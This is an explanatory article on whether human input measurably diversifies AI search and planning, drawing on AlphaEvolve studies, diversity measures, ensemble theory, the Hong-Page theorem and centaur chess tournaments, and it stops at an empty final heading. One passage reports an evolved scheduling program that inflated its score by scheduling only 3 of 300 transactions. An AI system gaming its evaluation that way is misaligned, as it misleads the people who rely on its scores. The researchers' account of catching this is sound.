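# Whether human input measurably diversifies AI search and planning

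## What it means for human input to diversify a search

Many AI systems work by search. A chess program tries out moves, a laboratory program tries out chemical mixtures, and a language model may write thousands of variants of a piece of code. In each case the software generates candidates, tests them and keeps the good ones. People often suggest candidates, rule some out, or make the final pick. Their input may lead the system to good options it would have missed, or it may only add error. Researchers have studied this question using chess tournaments, laboratory experiments, publication records and computer simulations, and their results depend heavily on what they compared the human contribution with.

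### Search, planning and exploration

Search means generating and testing candidate moves, designs, experiments or plans to find good ones. A newcomer to a city who is looking for a good place to eat is searching. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) uses this example to explain a trade-off. After some trial and error, the newcomer has a favourite restaurant. Going back there is exploitation, which means taking an option already known to be good. Trying an unfamiliar restaurant is exploration, which means taking an option whose value is uncertain. The newcomer would give up many good dinners by exploring every night, but might miss a better restaurant by never exploring.

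Planning is search over sequences of actions, where the value of a step depends on what follows it. Suppose the newcomer has a fixed sum to spend on eating out this week. Whether an expensive meal on Monday is a good idea depends on the other six evenings. Ten restaurants and seven evenings allow ten million possible weeks, too many to check. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* explains that making the best decision would require averaging over all possible futures, which no brain can do. People and programs both use shortcuts, which leave some possibilities unexamined. A partner whose shortcuts differ from the program's may examine some of the possibilities it missed.

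Someone new to a city can choose a restaurant by throwing a dart at a map (random exploration) or by visiting the places she knows least about (directed exploration). People explore in both ways, apparently by different means. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic stimulation to inhibit one area at the front of the brain, which reduced directed exploration but left random exploration intact. A person who joins a machine's search may contribute either kind, but a computer can explore randomly by itself with very little computation.

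### Where people enter

Human input can enter a search at several points in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for computer programs. A language model edits some of the better programs found so far, an evaluation function scores the results, and the high-scoring programs become candidates for editing in the next round. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. The mathematicians supplied a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program (usually a naive one) and the evaluation function.

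The language model had learned from text that people wrote, so human input was present before anyone took part in the search. "AI alone" can only mean that people add nothing further once the search begins.

People can also put forward proposals of their own. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes language-model agents that rewrite a large search-ranking model at Meta, train each new version and keep the changes that help. When progress stalled, an engineer wrote specific ideas into a file that the agents read on their next round. Or people can select among the machine's proposals. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to pick the next one. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) sets out a version that involves a person. In each of 30 rounds, the program offers five candidates and the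 person types the number of the one to test. The person can use judgement but can add little novelty, since they cannot go outside the five.

Steering is less precise and can move the search further. After the Meta agents failed eight times in a row while adjusting the training settings, the engineers redirected them towards the model's architecture. The engineers also kept a list of failed directions so that the agents wouldn't repeat them. One mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study had a score that gave no credit for near misses, so the search had no partial progress to build on. The mathematician and the development team worked out how to reward partial solutions. *MOOSE-Copilot* (2026) combines several of these kinds of input in an assistant for forming scientific hypotheses. An expert sets constraints at the start, picks the rough hypothesis to develop, and writes criticism that shapes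 the next draft.

Human input can also come at the final choice. An engineer at Meta reviews the finished model, and in centaur chess, where a human and a chess program play as one side, the human decides on every move.

A person who makes the final choice can improve the result but adds no variety to the options. Steering the search may even reduce variety, for example by forbidding some directions, and still improve the result. The effect of steering can be large. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) took a mathematical problem on which automated search had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). They reformulated the problem by hand so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three search methods they tried, simple and elaborate, then reached 0.3482.

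Variety can flow the other way too. Several of the changes that the Meta agents made were ones the human team had never tried.

### Three questions that run together

When people contribute to an AI search, we can ask whether the set of options became more varied, whether the best option improved, and whether chance would have done as well. Reports of successful human–AI work often answer only one of these questions but give the impression of having answered all three.

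Variety alone is easy to produce. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that strings of random symbols are as diverse as text can be, but useless. They had language models write programs in response to open-ended prompts, and counted only programs that ran without errors and behaved differently from one another. Models with no further training on human preferences looked more diverse by a conventional similarity measure, but the preference-trained models produced more distinct working programs, mainly because far more of their programs worked.

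The average quality of ideas can be a misleading guide to the quality of the best one. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, observe that an innovating firm would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 good ones. They trace the quality of the chosen idea to the average quality of the ideas, their number, the spread in their quality, and the group's ability to tell which are good. Suppose a program's ideas score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, while a mixed human–machine team's ideas score 45 with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas will score around 75 for the program and 83 for the team. With only two ideas each, the program's best will be higher, at around 56 to the team's 53. A weaker contributor who widens the spread can therefore lower the average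 but raise the best score, given enough ideas. The team benefits only if someone recognises the best one, and the groups in Girotra and colleagues' experiment were poor judges of their own ideas.

The extra spread could also come from another model. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They noticed that runs using only the most capable language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. They suggest this is because the cheaper model adds variance, even though its ideas are worse overall.

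A higher-scoring option is also not always a better one. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling program that beat the baseline fivefold by scheduling only 3 of its 300 transactions. Once the researchers required complete schedules, the advantage shrank to 2%. People who catch such tricks help the search, but they do so by removing options.

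Chance can also produce an apparent benefit from human input. Georgiev and colleagues report an impressive case of human guidance on a problem about finding small sets of points in a finite geometry with *q*² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that saved only about *q* log *q* points. When it was told that a saving of about *q*^(3/2) was possible, which is much more for large *q*, it quickly found savings of that order and eventually matched the known result. The hint plainly carried information, but the information came from the existing literature, and they report no run with an arbitrary target in its place. Gideoni and colleagues offer something closer to a test. With expert hints in the prompt, one search system reached the best earlier bound on a circle-packing problem in three runs out of three; with minimal hints, it did so in one out of three. That difference could be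 due to chance. If hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three hinted runs would be among the four one time in five.

Added variety is useful diversity if it raises the quality of the best option found or chosen, and noise if it does no better than random variation using the same resources.

### Measuring variety

Imagine ten plans, nine of them identical and one completely different. How varied is the set?

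One common measure is the average distance between pairs of options. *Divide and Learn* (2026) applies it to delivery-style routes, where two routes are far apart if they share few links. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ten plans score 0.2 because only 9 of the 45 pairs differ. Removing eight of the duplicates raises the score to 1 without adding any new plans. *Divide and Learn* corrects for a similar bias, which makes a method that finds a few extreme solutions look more diverse than one that finds many.

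Another approach measures how much of the space of possibilities the options cover. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes the simplest version, which divides the space into bins and reports the percentage filled. The ten plans fill two bins, so their percentage depends on how many bins the researcher drew. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) counts only bins that contain a viable solution, so non-viable solutions don't inflate the figure.

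One can also count distinct solutions. The plain count for the ten plans is two, which seems too high given how unevenly they are split. In *The Vendi Score* (2022), Friedman and Dieng borrow the idea of an effective number from ecology. Their method builds a table of similarities between all the items, scales it so that its eigenvalues λ sum to 1, and computes exp(−Σ λ log λ). A set with a score of *m* is as diverse as *m* completely dissimilar items. For the ten plans, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.4. If the plans had split five and five, the score would have been 2.

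Novelty measures how much an option differs from a record of earlier options, rather than from the other options in the set. *Planning as Optimization* (2019) describes a search that keeps an archive of the most unusual solutions so far and ranks each new generation together with it. Whether a solution counts as novel therefore depends on what the archive contains. For example, the changes that surprised the Meta team were new to its system, but the agents had drawn them from published research.

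None of these measures by itself registers whether the best plan got any better, so a study needs a separate figure for quality.

### The fair comparison

We can credit a person with an improvement only if we know what the same effort would have achieved without them. An experiment therefore needs four conditions: the AI alone with an equal budget, the AI plus random variation, the AI plus a different AI, and the AI plus a human.

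Each of the first three guards against wrongly crediting the human. More machine search might have found the option anyway. Random variation might have worked just as well to move the program away from its usual choices. In the simulations of *When Should AI Follow?* (2025), random exploration that is broad and uses few resources helps most where the human searchers are weakest. A second program with different habits might also have supplied the same variety, in which case the benefit came from the difference between the partners rather than from one of them being human.

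Few studies run all four arms. The word-guessing experiment in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) runs some of them. In its mixed games, either a person or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen at random each round, did the guessing. Other games of the same length used the AI alone. None of the four main conditions replaced the human with a second, different model.

Comparing search methods at an equal budget is hard. Oved and colleagues compared programs that a language model had evolved from earlier ones with programs that it wrote afresh from the task description. Researchers usually give both methods the same number of attempts, but an evolved attempt used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) because its prompt included earlier programs. With equal token use, the evolutionary methods won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.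 In a companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same team found that the ranking of methods can also change with the size of the budget. On one task, the method that came last with one run came first with forty. The effect of human input could likewise look large at a small budget and disappear at a larger one.

Human time should also be counted. Girotra and colleagues note that brainstorming experiments have long equalised total person-hours. There is no standard exchange rate, however, between an expert's hour and a machine's. At Meta, a typical trial took three and a half hours on 64 processors, so a few minutes of an engineer's thought added little. Where a trial uses only a few thousand tokens, the money spent on an expert's hour would buy many more trials.

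In this example of how the arms relate, a program never searches region B of some space, and B contains the best solution. Ten extra trials are available. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Who chooses the ten extra trials | Chance per trial | Chance of at least one success |
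|---|---|---|
| The same program | 0 | 0% |
| A random draw | 0.02 | 18% |
| A different program | 0.04 | 34% |
| A person | 0.05 | 40% |

Compared with the program alone, the person appears to add 40 percentage points. Compared with random trials, the person adds 22, and only those 22 points are the human contribution. The other 18 came from looking anywhere new. If the different program is available, choosing the person instead gains about 7 points. Cost may change the verdict again, since 26 random trials would match the person's ten. Random search is the better value whenever the person's time costs more than 16 extra trials.

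The formula assumes that the person's ten trials are independent, but someone with a single hunch may use all ten to test it. If the hunch has a 5% chance of being right, and no trial succeeds when it is wrong, the chance of success is at or below 5%, well below that of random draws. The person's trials therefore need to differ from one another as well as from the machine's.

Differences of this size are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling 40% from 18% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 65 repetitions of each arm. A laboratory can run that many with a simple task and paid volunteers, and laboratory studies with random controls exist, but a research team with one expert and one hard problem can't run enough repetitions.

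## When a weaker but different partner should help, in theory

Simple arithmetic can answer part of the question without an experiment. A person who is worse than an AI system can still improve the joint result. How much worse the person can be and still help depends on how the team combines the two contributions.

### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a person and a program each estimate a number, such as the cost of a plan, and the team averages the two. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* gives an exact formula for the error of such averages. Krogh and Vedelsby derived it for groups of neural networks, but the algebra holds for any estimators.

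Call the truth *y*, the members' estimates *f*ᵢ and their average *F*. Each member's error has two parts, the member's distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

*f*ᵢ − *y* = (*f*ᵢ − *F*) + (*F* − *y*)

Now square both sides and take the mean over the members. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(*F* − *y*)² = mean of (*f*ᵢ − *y*)² − mean of (*f*ᵢ − *F*)²

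The squared error of an ensemble's average prediction equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. This also holds for weighted averages if the weights sum to one.

Say the truth is 100 and the AI's estimate is 104, a squared error of 16. If the person's estimate is 90, more than twice as far off as the AI's, the average is 97 and the squared error falls to 9. That equals the two estimates' mean squared error, 58, minus their spread, 49. If the person's estimate is 80, the average is 92 and the squared error rises to 64. The spread grows to 144, but the mean squared error grows more, to 208.

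If the true value is 100 and the AI estimates 104, a plain average of the AI's and a person's estimates is more accurate than the AI's alone only if the person's estimate lies between 88 and 104. The person's error can be up to three times as large as the AI's if it is in the opposite direction, but no larger than the AI's if it is in the same direction.

Nobody knows the direction of an error in advance, so whether a weaker partner helps depends on the size and correlation of both partners' errors over many problems. Suppose neither partner is biased, the person's errors are typically *r* times as large as the AI's, and the two sets of errors have correlation ρ. The best weighted average then gives the person positive weight only if ρ is below 1/*r*. Krogh and Vedelsby note that an ensemble member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the others, that its best weight is zero.

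A person whose errors are twice as large as the AI's should therefore get some weight if the correlation between their errors and the AI's is below 0.5. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the person is 20%, which reduces the expected squared error by 20%. Adding a second, equally accurate AI would give the same reduction if the two AIs' errors had a correlation of 0.6. Whether a person or a second AI would help more depends partly on how strongly AI models' errors are correlated, which researchers have begun to measure.

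Disagreement that comes only from noise makes an average worse. Suppose the partner's estimate is the AI's own plus random noise of variance *v*. The members' mean squared error rises by *v*/2 but their spread rises by only *v*/4, so the average's squared error rises by the difference, *v*/4.

A team can calculate the spread without knowing the correct answer, so it can also use the spread to choose what to test next. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on a simple function, and for each new training example they picked, from 800 random inputs, the one on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned significantly better this way than from randomly chosen examples. A person and a program could similarly run their next experiment where their predictions differ most.

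### Choosing between two proposals

A team can't average two chess moves or two factory sites, so it has to pick one. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than individual ability when a group estimates a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on hard technical problems.

Suppose that out of 100 problems the AI solves 80 and the person solves 30, with 28 in common. Then only the AI solves 52, only the person solves 2, and neither solves 18. A perfect selector, who always knows whose answer is right, would get 82. Tossing a coin at each disagreement would get the 28 shared problems and, on average, half of the other 54, for a total of 55, far fewer than the 80 the team would get by always following the AI.

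The coin toss does no better when the partners' successes overlap less. If their successes were independent, both would solve the same 24 problems, and the person would solve 6 that the AI missed. At the extreme, the person could solve all 20 problems that the AI missed.

| Problems only the person solves | Coin toss | Selector right at 90% of disagreements | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 76.6 | 82 |
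| 6 | 55 | 79.8 | 86 |
| 20 | 55 | 91 | 100 |

The coin toss always yields the average of the partners' scores, however different the partners are. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) also found that random selection scored between the two partners in simulated chess teams. In the first two rows, even a selector who is right in 90% of disagreements does worse than the AI alone. In the original case, a selector who spots both of the person's successes beats the AI alone only by wrongly overruling it at most once in the other 52 cases.

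The person goes from 30 to 80 just by copying the AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies, people did better with AI advice mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were. Complementarity is a stricter standard because the team must beat its best member.

Some searches have a nearly perfect selector. In AlphaEvolve, the evaluation function selects among ideas, so a person's bad ideas waste only the trials spent on them. A plan whose results will take years to appear can't be tested this way. Someone has to judge it in advance, and a poor judge can easily lose more by choosing badly than the person's ideas add.

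### Confidence and shared errors

Confidence ratings can help select between partners' answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, combined the answers that people and image classifiers gave separately when identifying distorted pictures. According to OpenGov Asia, people rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while the classifier produced a continuous score. The combined answers were more accurate than those of either people or classifiers alone.

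Suppose a picture shows either a bottle or a chair, and the classifier puts the probability of a bottle at 55%. A person says it is a chair, and when they are this confident, they are right 80% of the time. If the two err independently, the person's answer multiplies the odds of a chair by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), raising its probability from 45% to 77%. If the classifier had been 95% sure of a bottle, a bottle would still be more likely after the same answer, at 83%.

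According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), a weaker partner can help only if each partner tends to be more accurate when more confident and the two make different errors. Steyvers and colleagues showed that a less accurate partner can still help if the gap in accuracy stays within a limit that rises as the correlation between the partners' confidence scores falls.

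In the example, multiplying by four would be a mistake if the same shadow had misled both partners. If the person had noticed nothing that the classifier missed, their answer should change nothing. People often ignore this kind of overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent of their own information even though both draw on the same evidence. In this model, the AI's help can make the person's decisions worse.

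Steyvers also said, according to OpenGov Asia, that a human paired with an AI was more accurate than two people or two algorithms. This is direct evidence that a second algorithm would not have helped as much as a person did, but it comes from image recognition with classifiers from 2022 or earlier.

### Diverse groups against groups of the best

The best-known theoretical case for different partners over better ones comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver starts from one solution, looks for better ones by some rule, and stops when the rule finds none. Members of a group can take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until they are all stuck. The argument has four stated premises:

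1. A solver never makes a solution worse.
2. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
3. Wherever the solution is not yet the best one, at least one solver in the pool can move on from it.
4. A single solver has the highest average score.

Hong and Page then compare two groups of equal size, one drawn at random from the pool and the other made up of the highest scorers in a much larger draw. If the random group is big enough, it will almost certainly include, for each sticking point, someone who can get past it, so the group will find the best solution. If the larger draw is big enough, it will contain enough copies of the single best solver to fill the second group, which will then get stuck wherever that solver does.

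Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand, with four solutions, a to d. The table adds solver names and average scores to the example.

| Start (value) | Best solver stops at | Useful partner stops at | Redundant partner stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.5) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
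| d (1) | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Together, the best solver and the useful partner always reach d. From a, the best solver moves to b, the useful partner moves to c, and the best solver finishes at d. The redundant partner scores as well alone as the useful one and also differs from the best solver, but it adds nothing because it can't move on from b either. A weaker partner helps only if it can move on from points where the stronger one gets stuck. The two weaker solvers average 0.81 as a pair, more than two copies of the best solver.

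Hong and Page also ran simulations. They placed 2,000 solutions with random values between 0 and 100 on a circle, and gave each solver three step lengths between 1 and 12. Groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.5, against 92.6 for the ten best. But the solvers differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best individual solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a person works with a far stronger program.

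In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its premises. If there are six kinds of solver, for example, the theorem might compare 50 solvers drawn at random with the best 50 out of 10,000 draws. The first group almost certainly contains all six kinds, including the best, while the second consists of 50 copies of the best one. Thompson also found a gap in the proof. If two solutions have equal value, a solver can satisfy the third premise by moving between them without improving anything. In the simulations, groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group. Thompson concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

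Ruling out ties repairs the proof. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, also answered the point about randomness. Hong and Page's measure counts the steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they are the same steps in a different order. When Grim and colleagues built groups to cover as many step lengths as possible, those groups significantly outperformed random ones.

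Grim and colleagues also found a more serious limit. On a random landscape, the best solvers are just lucky, and their success does not carry over to the next problem. When the researchers gave neighbouring solutions similar values, so that skill did carry over, groups of the best solvers did slightly better than random groups. Random groups regained the lead when the solvers had a wider range of step lengths to draw on. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, noticed that in nearly half of the draws in the original simulation, the members of the random group had all twelve step lengths between them. The group won by trying almost every option, and a computer can do that without a partner.

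The model also assumes perfect selection, since all the solvers agree on what every solution is worth and accept only improvements. Romaniega counts this shared measure of value and the unlimited copies of solvers among the theorem's hidden assumptions. In a similar theorem, under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, including no copies, ability beats diversity.

### When chance is enough

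A stuck program may not need a partner. A program that accepts only improvements will stop at the first solution with no better neighbours, even if much better ones lie further away. The simplest remedy is to restart it from random points. If 5% of starting points lead to the best solution, 60 restarts have a 95% chance of finding it. The best solver in Romaniega's example reaches d from half of the starting points, so five random starts give it a 97% chance of reaching d without the useful partner's help.

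Simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal, accepts a step that lowers the score by *d* with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the search. It accepts a 2-point loss 61% of the time at a temperature of 4, 14% of the time at 1, and almost never at 0.25. The search can therefore leave a mediocre solution early on and settle on one later.

Groups can also benefit from being less selective about which solutions they copy. In simulations from *Better than best* (Wu, 2024), agents who each copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform agents who always copied the best one available. If everyone copies the best, the group soon works on a single solution and explores little else.

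In all these cases, chance affects which solutions the program tries, and the program can still keep the best one it has found. In an average, however, noise directly changes the answer. So a person whose suggestions are no better than random could help a stuck search, even though they could make an averaged estimate worse.

Random restarts fail when good starting points are very rare. If one start in a million leads to the best solution, it takes about 700,000 restarts to have an even chance of finding it. A person who knows which thousandth of the space contains those starting points would cut the number to about 700.

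### Human hunches in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation can use such knowledge formally. Before the search begins, a person can supply a prior, a description of where good solutions probably lie. The program normally scores each candidate by its predicted value and the uncertainty of that prediction, then tests the one with the highest score. With a prior, it can multiply each score by the weight the person gave to the candidate's region before choosing which to test.

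An accurate prior lets the program skip early trials in poor regions, but a bad one leads to more of them. Suppose a person gives region A ten times the weight of region B, but the program's own score for B is three times as high. The program will keep testing A until disappointing results have lowered A's score far enough. If the person gave B zero weight, the program will never test B.

*Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2024) describes a method that reduces the prior's influence as the search goes on. For example, raising the weights to the power 1/*n* on trial *n* would shrink a tenfold preference to 3.2 on the second trial and 2.2 on the third. If nothing else changed, the program would then turn to B. Fading the prior limits the damage from a bad hunch but also reduces the benefit of a good one.

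In Savage and del Rio Chanona's method, a person repeatedly chooses from a short list of promising but distinct candidates. They tested it with simulated choosers of varying skill. On functions of two variables with no measurement noise, the chooser had to pick the best candidate 75% of the time to find good solutions faster than standard Bayesian optimisation. When the noise was 10% of the function's range, a chooser who picked at random did better than the standard method. An expert who beats the standard algorithm on a noisy problem may therefore be adding only random exploration.

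## Chess tournaments for humans using engines

Chess players have competed with engine help since 1998, and the engine has been the stronger partner for most of that time. In theory, a weaker partner helps if it finds good moves that the stronger one misses and someone recognises that they are good. Tournament records give some idea of how often that happened, but few tournaments let the same engines play alone for comparison.

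### Advanced chess and the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a match he played a year later in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, in which each player had a PC running chess software. They called the format advanced chess, and Kasparov hoped it would produce the best chess ever played.

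Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In León, where both players used engines, The Independent's *Chess* column reported that they finished level, with two wins each and two draws. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Using an engine had apparently raised the weaker player to the level of the stronger one. Neither engine played alone, so the match doesn't show whether the players improved on the engines' play.

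From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* (CSS) sponsored eight online "freestyle" tournaments, open to any combination of people and computers, including engines alone. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first one under the name ZackS. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they had ratings of 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they faced. Under the usual rating formula, a player that far below an opponent should score about 0.3%. ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster and a colleague rated over 2600, who also had computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, had been eliminated before the quarter-finals.

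Kasparov drew an often-repeated conclusion: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He added that it was superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. He described the better process as the amateurs' skill at getting their computers to look very deeply into positions.

A four-game final can't support such a general claim. If the finalists had been equally strong and half of their games had ended in draws, ZackS would have won the final 36% of the time. The team had also won its way through the earlier rounds, so luck alone is unlikely to explain its tournament win. But Cramton and Stephen used four different engines on three computers. Measuring how much the two people added would have required comparing the team with a program that ran the same four engines and combined their choices automatically.

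Results in later tournaments were mixed. Less than a year after Hydra's early exit, a team that relied on Hydra won the second tournament. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the engine Rybka, playing unattended on 32 processors, came first in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament in June 2007, scoring 6.5 out of 8 in a field of 112. None of the grandmasters qualified. About half of the entrants let their engines play automatically, and five of the ten qualifiers were engines playing alone, so having a person choose the moves made no visible difference to the chance of qualifying.

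Even the unattended engines had some human input. Sujay Jagannathan, who ran the 32-processor machine, had come second last with it in the previous final. He credited the improvement to fewer bugs, some luck and a better opening book (the prepared moves an engine plays before it starts calculating).

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, 30 players competed online over 29 rounds. In each round they could play as centaurs or let an engine play by itself. Anson Williams of England and his helpers won with 20.5 points, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results of all 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 rounds.

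| Engine playing alone | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

This is weak evidence that the centaurs were better. If neither side had an advantage, 37 decisive games would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. The centaurs also moved first, as White, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. Averaging those figures gives 54%, a lead of about 30 rating points.

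Computing power also differed. Most participants had two PCs for analysis, so a centaur could often run more machine search than an engine on one computer. Cryptic, a private engine, scored evenly against the centaurs while running on machines with 16 or more processor cores, far more than most players had. More machine search may have helped as much as the human contribution, although Cryptic was also a different engine, and 30 games is a small sample.

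Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening. They could steer towards positions they understood, or towards a suspected weakness of the opposing engine. In the earlier freestyle tournaments, centaurs had done best in events where they knew their opponents in advance. So people helped partly through their knowledge of the opponent, which an engine doesn't use when analysing a position.

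After the opening, the players compared engines, chose between moves that an engine rated as equal, and decided which lines deserved deeper analysis. This work took time, and people made mistakes operating the software. An engine playing alone avoided these delays and could calculate throughout its opponent's turn.

A position from the ninth round shows how a good human suggestion could shorten an engine's search. Black could win with a queen check, but the win depended on a later rook sacrifice whose benefit took about ten moves to appear. On a four-core computer, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the check. When someone entered the check and the obvious moves that followed, Stockfish found the sacrifice in half a minute. Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first. Erdogan Günes, who had Black, trusted his engines' evaluation of the position as a draw and missed the win. His opponent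 noticed it because he was running a different engine, Komodo.

### Judging the moves instead of the results

Game results depend partly on luck and on the strength of the opposition, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan examined the moves themselves. In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. A performance is at least 100 moves by one entrant. Half of the engine performances came from international computer competitions and half from CEGT, a website that runs long matches between engines. Regan used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to evaluate all the moves.

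Regan first ranked the performances by how often the player's move matched Stockfish's first choice. Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. He then ranked them by average error, meaning how far below its first choice Stockfish rated the moves played. On this measure the freestyle entrants took slightly less than an equal share of the top places, whether or not he scaled the errors to allow for lopsided positions. The CEGT engines did best on error, but they also had more time. They got two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players got 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus 15 to 30 seconds a move.

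It is questionable to use an engine to grade people who are trying to improve on engines. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had. If a centaur found a good move that took an hour of analysis to appreciate, Stockfish may have scored it as a mistake. Regan compares his method to a net that most particles slip through but that can still show which of two bodies of water has more of them. This works if both bodies contain the same mix of particle sizes. If people specialise in good moves that engines undervalue, the method will miss much of what they add.

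The engine used to judge moves may also overrate those made by related engines. Regan used Rybka 3 in an earlier version of the study, but many freestyle teams had used older versions of Rybka. He switched to Stockfish 4 because only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed when the teams were playing.

Another problem with the matching score is that it depends on the positions a player reaches. When a position has only one good move, nearly every strong player finds it, so a player who reaches more such positions will match the judge more often. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) found that freestyle teams did reach more of them. The study used Rybka 3 to evaluate every reasonable move in 129 games from three freestyle finals and 84 games between leading engines of the same period. A statistical model then predicted that a player rated 2500 would pick the judge's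 first choice 54.5% of the time in the freestyle games and 50.0% in the engine games. Some of the freestyle teams' lead in matching moves therefore came from the positions they played rather than from how well they played them.

The engine games also ran longer, with about 30 analysed moves per game after move 60, compared with about 6 in the freestyle games. These long endings don't fully explain the difference, which shrank only to 54.9% against 51.7% when Regan and colleagues left out the moves after move 60.

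People using engines played games with a smaller range of reasonable moves than engines playing alone. Regan and colleagues suggest that engines tend to wait and keep good options in reserve, while people using the same engines force a crisis earlier. The human players steered the search towards positions with fewer good options. Different people might still force a crisis in different ways, which would make a collection of games more varied, but the study did not measure this.

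Narrower games were not worse games. The same model can estimate a rating from the moves, allowing for how difficult the positions were.

| Games | Estimated rating | First 60 moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

In 2007 and 2008, the centaurs led the engines by 121 points over whole games and by 56 over the first 60 moves. These figures may overstate the centaurs' lead, because the finalists were the best teams from large fields and Rybka 3 was again used to evaluate the moves. By 2013 the lead had gone, though the freestyle players' engines were five years older. In a first look at the 2014 Freestyle Battle, Regan and colleagues found that people still made the games more forcing but no longer played better than current engines alone.

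### Correspondence chess

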